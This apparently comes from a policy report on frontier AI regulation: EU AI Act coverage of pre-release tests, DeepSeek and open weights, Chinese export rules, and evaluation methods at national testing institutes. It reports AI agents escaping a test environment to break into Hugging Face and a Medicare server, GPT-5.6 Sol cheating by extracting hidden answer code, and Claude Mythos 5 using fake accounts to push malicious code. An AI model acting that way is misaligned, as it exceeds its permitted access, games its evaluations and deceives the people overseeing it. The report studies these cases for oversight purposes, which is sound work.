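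Australia is also considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent serious misconduct by an AI system. Hacking offences usually depend on what a person intended, which makes them awkward to apply when a developer asked for health statistics and its agent broke into a server. A failure-to-prevent offence would instead depend on whether the company had taken adequate precautions. HeadTopics says the Medicare breach broke no current law, but no court has ruled on this. The Australian Federal Police said they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

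### Whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes

Whether the AI Act applies to these incidents is disputed because they happened during testing. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development carried out before a model goes on the market or into service. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the reporting duty in Article 55 applies only to providers of models already on the market. The Act defines putting a model on the market as supplying it for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity. A research model is not supplied to anyone when it breaks into a server, and Article 2(8) contains no exception for tests that go wrong.

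A Commission official, quoted in Italian by Punto Informatico, said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The official's statement did not cite a provision that says this.

The Act's text gives the Commission some support. The duty to reduce systemic risks extends to risks from a model's development, which would be odd if the Act excluded everything before sale. Article 2(8) also says that its exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions". OpenAI's agents did attack a live company, Hugging Face, but the Act defines real-world testing as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, and OpenAI did not intend to test its agents there.

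Another provision extends the Act to foreign providers when people use a system's output in the EU. But it refers to AI systems, and the duties at issue here belong to providers of general-purpose models. The Commission would have to persuade a court to read the provision and those duties together.

GPT-5.6 Sol may give the Commission an easier case, because it took part in the Hugging Face attack alongside the unreleased model. If GPT-5.6 Sol was on the EU market at the time, OpenAI already had duties for it, including assessing what it could do when combined with other models and tools. OpenAI would probably reply that it was testing a version with its safety filters off, which no customer could buy. A court would then have to decide whether removing the filters creates a legally different model. That conclusion seems hard to accept, since the trained parameters are the same and a provider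 could then escape its duties by changing a setting.

For the unreleased model, a court would have to decide whether Article 2(8) exempts an activity until the model goes on sale, or only while the test stays inside the developer's own systems. If it chose the second reading, it would also have to decide how much effect in Europe is enough for the law to apply. Hugging Face is an American company, so the Commission would probably have to point to European users of its platform or to the European systems that agents attacked.

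The lawyers have the better argument on the wording, at least for the unreleased model. The Commission's reading fits the Act's purpose better, but a company facing a fine is entitled to a reasonably clear rule. The attack also came before the Commission could fine providers, so OpenAI could argue that a fine for what happened in July would be retroactive. The Commission might have a stronger case about what the company did or failed to report afterwards.

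Küsters suggests that the Commission clarify how developers should report serious incidents from internal tests, perhaps through the Code or guidance on Article 55. A change to the Code would bind only companies that agreed to it, and guidance cannot extend a law beyond its text. If the narrower reading is right, reliably closing the gap would require amending the law. The gap should be closed because developers usually run their most demanding tests before release, often with safeguards switched off.

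### The Commission's incomplete picture

On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic follow-up questions, including which models had behaved unexpectedly. Commissioner Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that companies had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall view. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* reports that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. Virkkunen added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

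The German wiki illustrates both problems. Outside researchers found the agents' roughly 18,000 posts, and OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September. It later filed a report with the Commission, which would not say when it received the report. The date matters because the Act requires reports "without undue delay". Filing the report does not show that OpenAI accepts the Commission's reading of the Act, and the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

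Virkkunen also knew of incidents at other companies. In October she had mentioned Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluators, but the November questions went only to OpenAI and Anthropic. The two companies that had disclosed the most therefore faced the most detailed questions. This is an understandable way to start an inquiry, but it could lead other developers to disclose less.

Virkkunen said in an interview reported by AWP, a Swiss news agency, that a company should not put a system on the market if it considers the system very dangerous. Withholding the system from the market would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because an unreleased model led that attack.

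### Where the overlapping powers stopped

The involvement of several authorities produced information that a single regulator might have missed. OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing its training runs after the Hugging Face revelations. A senior executive then gave a public explanation at the Australian hearing, and the tabled documents showed delays within the government as well as at OpenAI. The American states' demands may preserve evidence that foreign authorities would struggle to secure.

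None of these authorities had clear power to stop a dangerous internal test. The Commission can restrict a model's sale in the EU, but that does little about an unreleased model running in California. The FTC can pursue deception, and the states can punish some failures to report. Export controls like those used against Fable 5 would not ordinarily stop American employees from testing a model at their own company. The public actions focused on what the agents had done and how the companies had responded, and no authority publicly ruled that any model had crossed a cyber capability threshold.

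Australia's proposed regulator would run its own evaluations and oversee security controls during deployment and also during development, which the EU's Act may exclude. But an Australian inspector would need cooperation from OpenAI or help from American authorities to examine a test in San Francisco. The AI Kill Switch Act, proposed in Congress, would give federal officials emergency authority to intervene and require developers of certain powerful systems to keep the technical ability to shut them down.

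Using such a power would also depend on someone reporting a problem. An OpenAI team saw models reaching the open internet from their test environment in late May. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and the on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. No outside authority had a clear right to be told about either warning.

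## DeepSeek and models whose weights are public

OpenAI and Anthropic could at least shut down their escaped agents, because they controlled the models' weights. The Chinese developer DeepSeek gives up that control by publishing its weights for anyone to download and run. It also runs a chatbot on its own servers, which people can use through a website and a phone app. In January 2025 it claimed that its new model, R1, rivalled much larger American systems at a fraction of the cost, and the app quickly became popular abroad.

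Regulators in several countries acted against DeepSeek within weeks. Most relied on data-protection law or government security policy, because the company stores users' prompts and files in China. None acted on a finding that the model had reached a dangerous level of capability.

### Action against the app

| Place | Legal ground | Measure | Effect on the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, January 2025 | Data protection | Order to stop processing the data of people in Italy | Gone from app stores; website still reachable on the day of the order |
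| South Korea, February to April 2025 | Data protection | New downloads suspended, then required changes | Back after about two months |
| Berlin, May 2025 onwards | Data protection and platform law | Request to DeepSeek, then notices to Apple and Google | None by the end of 2025 |
| Australia and Taiwan, February 2025; Czech Republic, July 2025 | Government security | Bans on official use | Private use unaffected |
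| United States, October 2026 | National security | Ban in civilian federal agencies | Private use unaffected |

Italy's data-protection authority wrote to DeepSeek on 28 January 2025. The company replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market, had removed its app from Italian stores and was not subject to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The authority disagreed because people in Italy could use the service. Its order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, 2025), lists several breaches, including an incomplete privacy policy available only in English and the lack of an EU representative. The website still worked that day for anyone who had already registered.

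DeepSeek later cooperated with a different Italian regulator, the competition authority. According to a Reuters list of measures in Newsmax's *Governments Turn the Heat Up on DeepSeek* (2026), the authority investigated whether DeepSeek had failed to warn users that its chatbot can produce false information, and closed the case in return for binding commitments.

In May 2025, Berlin's data-protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to withdraw its app from German stores, stop sending data to China or meet the legal conditions for doing so. The company did not comply. Matussek (2025) reports in *Apple, Google warned by Germany that DeepSeek is illegal* that Kamp could have fined it but chose not to because she could not have collected the money in China.

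Kamp turned instead to companies that do have offices in the EU. On 27 June, the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) notified Apple and Google under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, that the app was illegal content. Both refused to block it, according to the office's annual report (Berliner Beauftragte für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit, *Jahresbericht 2025*). Almost eight months after the first request, the office was preparing a complaint about their refusal.

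The law professor Theodore Christakis thinks Kamp used the wrong legal tool. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* summarises his argument that an Article 16 notice only informs a platform of an allegation, while an order under Article 9 would have been binding and open to appeal. The refusals support this argument. He also argues that a foreign company collecting data directly from Europeans does not "transfer" it in the GDPR's sense. This second argument is less convincing because Kamp's office also complained that DeepSeek passed the data on to other Chinese companies.

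South Korea won the most concessions from DeepSeek. The company admitted that it had not fully considered Korean law, halted new downloads and, by 10 April, stopped sending users' prompts to a Chinese cloud company, according to CADE's *Privacy violations*. The regulator told it to destroy the prompts already sent and obtain proper consent for future transfers. DeepSeek also added age checks, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025). The regulator recommended that it appoint a domestic representative, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Sanctioned by PIPC for Unauthorized Overseas Transfer of Data*.

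DeepSeek presumably cooperated because it wanted its Korean users back, but the Korean demands were also easier to meet. A company can change a consent form or stop using a particular cloud provider, whereas Kamp objected partly to Chinese authorities' access to data held by Chinese companies, which DeepSeek cannot change.

The American ban is broader in that it also covers tools that other companies build with DeepSeek's models, according to Khaleej Times' *US bans use of China's DeepSeek by government agencies* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security's order, made public on 19 October 2026, therefore applies to a downloaded copy running in Virginia as well as to the app. It also binds federal contractors and subcontractors, as ITPro's *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* reports. Compliance could be hard to check because a contractor may not know which models its software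 suppliers used.

At least 17 American states had similar bans on government systems by November 2025, but private use remained legal, according to BGR's *These US States Have Outlawed DeepSeek*. In *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*, published by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, an analyst says that Washington can keep the models out of federal agencies but cannot contain their wider adoption. He seems right about this, although he is not neutral.

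None of these measures removed the weights from circulation. The privacy cases could not easily have done so, because a hospital that runs R1 on its own computers sends no prompts to China. In the week of the Italian order, Microsoft and Amazon both began offering R1 on their own clouds. Hosting it there was a decent solution to the privacy problem, but it would not help regulators who were worried about what the model could do.

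### Why a recall does not work

R1 has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 700 gigabytes at one byte each and fit on an ordinary external hard drive. Running the full model quickly typically requires a server with about eight high-end AI chips. People could therefore easily copy a dangerous model even if they lacked the hardware to run it quickly.

Suppose a developer publishes a model on 1 March, and a government institute finds on 1 April that the model has crossed a threshold for cyberattacks. The regulator orders a recall, and the developer deletes its download page the same day. People who downloaded the model in March still have it. The developer doesn't know who most of them are and cannot remotely disable their copies. Many will have made compressed or modified versions and shared them under other names.

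Evaluators are also quite likely to discover only after release that a model crosses a threshold, because they keep getting better at drawing out a model's abilities and new tools can make an old model more dangerous. A company that hosts its model can respond by adding another filter, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. When the weights are public, users can skip the filter, and they can often remove the model's built-in refusals with a little further training.

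Berlin's Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information warns that removing someone's personal data from a published model may require deleting or retraining every copy. Deletion is much more realistic for a private model. South Korea's data-protection regulator ordered a private model deleted after finding that the payment company Kakao Pay had illegally sent customer data to China, according to IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles*.

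### Where authorities can still intervene

After release, governments can still put pressure on companies that help people find, run or sell a model:

| Point of control | Who has authority | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting platforms, such as Hugging Face | The platform's home country; the EU for services offered there | Existing copies, mirror sites and file-sharing networks |
| Cloud providers | The countries where the provider and its data centres are | Privately owned servers and clouds elsewhere |
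| App stores | Countries where Apple and Google operate | Websites and downloaded weights |
| Commercial deployers, meaning businesses that use the model in their products | The countries where they operate | Criminals, hobbyists and foreign states |
| Chip supply | Mainly the United States, through export controls | Chips already sold or smuggled, and models small enough for ordinary computers |

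Speed matters most when regulators order hosting platforms to remove a model. An order within a few hours of release might keep the model from most casual users, but after a month it would mainly inconvenience people who wanted to study it. Alibaba also runs a hosting platform in China, so an American order to Hugging Face would not remove every official copy.

Cloud providers can do more to stop an attacker who has the weights but cannot afford the servers to run them. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. But a provider cannot tell from an identity check what a customer is running, and if it searched for a known model's files, it could miss a slightly altered copy.

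Authorities have the clearest power over commercial deployers, because courts can reach their offices and bank accounts. A bank, for example, would probably stop using a banned model within a week, but it was already unlikely to use the model to attack a power station.

Chip controls take effect slowly. Newsmax reports that the Trump administration has considered stopping DeepSeek from buying American technology. A ban might delay the company's next model or limit how many people it can serve, but the weights it has already published would still run on chips elsewhere. DeepSeek also released smaller models distilled from R1, and the smallest run on a laptop.

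All of these controls can reduce how many people use a dangerous model. They are much worse at stopping one determined group, which is the main purpose of a threshold for biological weapons or major cyberattacks. For those dangers, someone has to make the decision before the weights are published.

### Open weights under the AI Act

The AI Act partly exempts providers that publish a model's weights under a free and open-source licence. They do not have to prepare the technical documents that other providers keep for the AI Office and give to businesses building on the model. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

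The exemption ends if the model poses systemic risk. The provider then has the same duties as OpenAI or Google, and the Commission has the same powers over it.

R1 probably fell outside that category at first. DeepSeek reported that V3, the model R1 is built on, uses 37 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of one) and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training V3 took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about a third of the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk, although the Commission can designate models below that threshold, and about a thirtieth of the compute that triggers the American state laws.

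Some duties are also difficult to carry out when a model's weights are public. A provider can monitor its own service for misuse but not copies run on other people's servers, so its incident reports will depend heavily on news stories and researchers. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so whoever does it would normally have no provider duties.

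Releasing one model's weights can lower the security required for every weaker model, including those of other companies. The Code of Practice exempts a provider from its security commitment for any model less capable than one whose weights are already public. The exemption is logical, since there is little point in guarding an inferior model from theft.

### What Chinese law requires of DeepSeek

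China regulates DeepSeek's chatbot more strictly than any foreign government does. Rules in force since August 2023 apply to generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion, the provider must complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. A service's output must uphold "core socialist values". A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model and report the matter. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content.

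This system relies partly on test scores. A technical document from February 2024, later turned into a national standard, requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions on a separate list. A company that fails may be unable to launch its service. But these tests mostly measure whether the model produces forbidden content, such as political material, discrimination or infringements of people's rights, and do not measure how much it could help someone build a weapon or break into a network. The 2023 rules govern services to the Chinese public, so on a plain reading they do not cover uploading weights for foreigners.

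On 16 October 2026, two Chinese ministries published a draft that comes closer to a capability threshold. It would add 40 technologies to the export-control list, 23 of them in AI. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) counts 14 bans and 26 licence requirements. Consultation ran until 15 November, but companies had to start registering exports of all 40 technologies immediately.

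China's proposed export bans would cover the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, according to *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News. Other models would need a licence if they exceeded 10²⁶ operations of training compute, exceeded two trillion parameters, or ranked in the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards, according to Shivam (2026) in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* instead describes training on "important data" as a condition that applies together with the size or ranking limit.

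The Commerce Ministry says the controls would help prevent attacks on critical infrastructure and keep AI under human control. The limits fit these aims poorly because a leaderboard position measures how a model compares with others, not whether it can carry out an attack. The Straits Times says the rankings would include safety, so a model might apparently need a licence because it was unusually safe.

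The draft would also exempt open-source technology already in the public domain, and other open-source exports could get automatic licences. Use through a website or programming interface would remain unrestricted, according to Shivam. This is almost the reverse of the American order on Fable 5, which restricted access to a model whose weights never left the company.

No Chinese rule in force appears to impose binding consequences when a model is found to have a measured dangerous capability, but the idea has some support in China. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) recommends dangerous-capability tests before deployment and thresholds set in advance, at least where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. The report's contributors include people from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Tencent, but it does not represent official policy.

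### How long a partial threshold delays access

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute put the gap on cyber tasks at four to seven months.

Suppose an American company releases a closed model on 1 January 2027 that crosses a cyber threshold, and the United States and EU restrict access to it. If the gap holds, an open model with similar abilities would appear between about 1 May and 1 August. If its developer's home country had no such threshold, anyone with enough hardware could use it, including people in the United States and EU.

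A few months can still be valuable, because software companies could use the restricted model to find and fix flaws before attackers had anything comparable. This is the idea behind Anthropic's Project Glasswing. But regulators would have to act quickly, and Berlin's attempt to block one app lasted longer than the institute's upper estimate.

The delay could vary by danger, because open models might catch up faster in programming than in biology. The restriction might also lengthen the delay. The United States accuses DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of copying the abilities of American models, and it is harder for a laboratory to distil a model without access to it. If China began refusing licences for its largest models, the delay could grow further.

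### The case for publishing weights

Public weights let researchers examine a model without the developer's permission. They can look for hidden behaviour, publish unwelcome results and repeat a test on the same model years later. With a hosted model, the company can change the system between tests or close the researcher's account. Homeland Security worries that DeepSeek's models might contain malware or security flaws, and outsiders can check for these far better with the weights than through a chatbot.

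Open models also protect users from foreign governments and suppliers. When Washington restricted Fable 5, customers abroad lost it within hours, but nobody could have switched off a model those customers had already downloaded. Shivam notes that companies can also keep their data at home and control their costs. Indian businesses already use models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, but they could still lose access to future Chinese models under the proposed controls.

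These are very good reasons to publish most models. They are weaker for a model that could help a small group kill thousands of people, because a dangerous user would be as protected from a shutdown as an honest one. Few governments have worked out how to handle this. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements in the area that includes open-source governance.

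As a compromise, developers could offer a new model only through their own servers for a few months, let outsiders test it, and publish the weights if it stayed below the threshold. Researchers and foreign businesses would still get most of the benefits, slightly later. Developers would lose some of the publicity and goodwill that come from an immediate release, so many would not wait voluntarily. Only the Chinese government is in a position to make DeepSeek wait.

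## Government testing institutes and whether their results can be shared

A waiting period before release is useful only if somebody competent tests the model during it. Few governments can do this alone, because testing a frontier model takes scarce specialists, a lot of computing power and access that the developer controls. If governments could rely on one another's results, Kenya would not need to repeat tests that Britain had already done, but two competent testers can get very different results from the same model.

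### A network without powers

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together public testing bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025, members renamed it and made the UK the coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

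The *Mission statement* that founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes sets out what members "intend" and "plan" to do together, "in line with our mandates", so each member keeps whatever powers its own government has given it. The European Commission can restrict a model's sale, while the UK's AI Security Institute cannot order a company to do anything. The network cannot demand access to a model, order a test or rule that a model has crossed a threshold. It is a fairly weak coordination body, since it develops common methods but does not appear to review how members use them.

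In February 2026, the network's members published a list of agreed practices and open questions, according to an announcement by the US standards agency NIST, *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. Their first full guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), followed in July, when they met in Seoul. It covers tests in which software, often another AI model, grades the answers.

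The guidance leaves out most of what a threshold would depend on. It excludes tests of agents, which matter most for cyberattacks. It also excludes attempts to break safeguards and "human uplift" studies, which compare what people achieve with a model to what they achieve with, for example, an internet search. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold for biological and chemical weapons essentially concerns uplift. The guidance does not cover how to interpret results, so two regulators could follow it exactly and still disagree about what a score means. Members plan to work on agents next, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

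Members also cooperate in pairs. The UK and US institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them, and the UK and Australian institutes agreed in May 2026 to share research findings. Several national institutes use Inspect, the UK institute's free testing software. Sharing software removes some accidental differences between tests, but each tester still chooses the questions and settings.

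### What the joint tests found

The network has published three joint testing exercises. The first accompanied the network's launch in 2024. In the second, published in February 2025, members tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third, published in July 2025, tested AI agents.

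*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists nine participants in the third exercise, every member except the United States. The UK led the part on cybersecurity, and the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the tests for that part, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Singapore led the other part, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information.

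Singapore's part used 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Some tasks openly asked the agent to do harm, such as finding a fake passport. Others were ordinary requests involving a file with a hidden instruction to steal data. A third group was harmless but easy to mishandle, such as posting a list of tweets when one of them contained a password. The agents used simulated tools, so they could not harm anyone.

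An agent passed if it behaved safely, but refusing a harmless request counted as a failure. People graded every result, and two other AI models graded the same results separately.

| Model | Role | Result across the nine languages |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (larger, closed weights) | Agent | Passed about 33% to 57% of tasks, 46% on average |
| Model B (smaller, open weights) | Agent | Passed about 14% to 35% of tasks, 23% on average |
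| Model C (large, closed weights) | Grader | Disagreed with the human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks |
| Model D (smaller, open weights) | Grader | Disagreed with the human graders on 23% to 41% of tasks |

Many disagreements were about whether a request was harmful. In one task, the user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal account, and the automated graders classified this as benign. In other tasks, an agent started on a malicious request and then stopped to ask a question. People usually failed the agent for starting, while some automated graders passed it for not finishing. The automated graders were generally more lenient than people, although both were stricter in Mandarin Chinese.

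The direction of these errors matters as much as their number. Suppose human graders pass 72 of 156 tasks, or 46%, and an automated grader disagrees with them on 31. If the disagreements cancel out, the score stays near 46%. If the automated grader passes all 31 tasks and the humans failed them, the score rises to 103 tasks, or 66%. Whether the model crossed a legal threshold of 50% would then depend on which grader was used.

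People also disagreed, for example about whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name. Translation caused other differences. Sometimes a translator changed a name in the task but not in the simulated tool, so the tool failed. Seah and colleagues ran each combination of language and model only once and warn that a gap of two percentage points amounts to about three tasks.

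Nine institutes took part in the exercise, but Singapore ran the main tests and the others mostly translated tasks and graded answers. This made the exercise a weaker check on reproducibility than if each institute had designed and run its own test, in which case the results would probably have differed more.

Two members, the Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026), followed up with a joint evaluation of how agents leak data during ordinary use, partly because the earlier exercise had exposed inconsistent grading.

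### Two results that depended on the method

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much one grading rule can matter. METR measures a "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways:

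| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

If a law imposed duties on any model with a time horizon above 40 hours (a normal working week), METR's usual rule would put GPT-5.6 Sol below the threshold, while both of the other rules would put it above. A few results can also change a high estimate substantially, because only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or longer, as The Decoder notes.

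Whether a test should count cheating as failure depends on the danger it is meant to detect. If the concern is automated research, counting it as failure makes sense, because a model that steals the answer to a programming task has not shown that it can do the programming. For a cyber threshold, breaking into the grading system is evidence of the ability being tested, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

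METR considered none of the three figures robust, but it still concluded from other test scores and the general trend in AI capabilities that the model fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. An imprecise measurement can be enough to support such a conclusion when a model is far from the threshold. But OpenAI supplied the other scores, so a foreign regulator that accepted METR's conclusion would also be relying partly on OpenAI.

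GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out, differed because of the test harness, the software that connects a model to the test. With the standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. A second harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long conversations. ARC-AGI-3 does not measure a dangerous capability, but the harness could also affect results on a test that does.

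| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the two best scores as 62.7% and 99.9%, from runs at different levels of reasoning effort. At the same "high" setting, the gap was larger, at 45 percentage points. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best standard run.

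ARC Prize, which runs the test, now publishes both results because they have different uses. The standard harness compares models from different companies under the same conditions. The Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. A danger threshold should usually rely on the second kind of result, since an attacker will use whatever tools work best.

Comparing scores from different harnesses can badly mislead people. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. TNW admits it made the same mistake. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had shown how much Sol gained from similar features. A regulator who made this comparison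 would credit the model with some of the improvement that came from the software around it.

### Other reasons testers disagree

**Elicitation** means getting a model to show what it can do by improving its instructions or tools, or by giving it more time. In May 2026, the UK institute reported tests of Claude Mythos Preview with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task (Shah, 2026, *Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The limit made models easier to compare, but the results understated what they could achieve. In other experiments the institute allowed up to 100 million tokens, 40 times as many. A poorer institute might only be able to afford the lower limit, and would then be more likely to report that a model was safe.

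Two testers can also reach opposite conclusions about the same model if they run different numbers of attempts. The same tests included Cooling Tower, a simulated network that no model had previously broken through. A newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate is 30%, a tester who runs only three attempts has a 0.7³ ≈ 34% chance of seeing no success, and might then report that the model cannot do the task. A tester who runs ten has a 97% chance of seeing at least one success.

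One product name can also cover different model versions. A newer version of Mythos Preview appeared about a month after the original launch, so an institute that tested "Mythos Preview" in April and another that tested it in May could have reached opposite conclusions about Cooling Tower and both been right. Even an identical model can perform differently on different companies' servers, for example because one company runs it at lower numerical precision to save money.

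**Test awareness** is harder to control. A model may behave differently if something in the task suggests that it is a test, and it can recognise a test without mentioning it, according to the network's guidance. During a UK institute evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). They broadly agree on what happened in the tests but disagree about what it implies for behaviour elsewhere.

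Keeping a test confidential makes its results more accurate, because developers cannot train on the questions, and it keeps dangerous details about weapons from spreading. But other countries cannot repeat a test they have not seen. The American cyber threshold under Executive Order 14409 uses classified tests, so most foreign regulators would have to accept the results without checking them.

Canada's institute recommends publishing a test's purpose and method while withholding dangerous questions and details of how to defeat safeguards. This would help outsiders spot a poor method, but not a faulty question. Two institutes could also exchange their secret questions under a security agreement, or test the same model with separate sets of questions and compare conclusions. The second approach costs more, but one bad set is less likely to mislead both institutes.

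### What a result would need to include

The network's guidance and METR's experience suggest a fuller list than the one in Christoph's proposed standard summary:

| What the result should state | Why another regulator needs it |
|---|---|
| The exact ability measured and the real danger it represents | A high score in a quiz about biology may not mean that a model can help in a laboratory |
| The model version, the date and the company that hosted it | A later version or another host may perform differently |
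| Whether safeguards were on, and any attempts to defeat them | A filtered product can hide what the underlying model can do |
| The harness, instructions and tools | Astra's score changed by 45 percentage points with the harness |
| Reasoning effort, token limit and number of attempts | Each can turn an apparent failure into a success |
| Where the questions came from and whether the developer could have seen them | Training on the questions inflates the score |
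| Who or what graded the answers, and how often graders disagreed | Automated graders are often too lenient |
| The treatment of cheating and technical failures | It moved GPT-5.6 Sol from 11.3 to over 270 hours |
| Signs that the model recognised the test | Its behaviour in ordinary use may be different |
| The margin of error | A score close to a threshold may not settle which side the model is on |
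| Who paid, and whether the developer could block publication | The published report may omit something important |

The margin of error can be large when few questions are kept for the final score. As a starting point, the guidance recommends using 70% to 80% of the questions to improve the test settings and the rest for the final score. With 156 tasks, that would leave 31 to 47 for the final score. If a model passed half of 40 final questions, the 95% margin of error would be about 15 percentage points either way, so the test could not reliably distinguish a model at 45% from one at 55%.

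The last item in the table matters even for reputable testers. OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change METR's conclusions. But it acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information, and it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

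Testers should also share detailed logs where they safely can. Because METR published all three calculations, a regulator with a different view of cheating can choose another figure without repeating the evaluation. Reporting only that the model had "passed" would have been much less useful. Whether the regulator may legally rely on a foreign result is a separate question, which aviation and medicines authorities have had to settle by agreement.

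### Britain's access to American models

Even with a good method, an institute needs access to the model. The UK institute, founded in November 2023, has no legal power to demand it. Developers usually give the institute new models before release under voluntary agreements, as American developers do with CAISI. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit these pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, but warn that the institute can no longer assume it will get access.

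Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to selected partners on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to the institute. The Financial Times reported the decision, and IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* called it the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. In a September letter quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, the institute wrote that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model".

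Anthropic has not publicly explained why it excluded the institute. It declined to comment to the Financial Times, but had said it was coordinating with the US government to widen access at home and abroad, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*. Dünya's *Anthropic İngiltere’ye kapıyı kapattı* reports that Anthropic's stated policy was to offer Mythos 5.1 only to vetted organisations, all of them in the United States for now. The restriction covered every foreign organisation, so headlines about Anthropic avoiding a British safety review are a little misleading. Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked for the restriction, but nobody has confirmed this.

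OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its public release that month. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that a senior US official defended this as existing policy for "every new frontier model". British testers regained access 17 days after Politico's report, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri.

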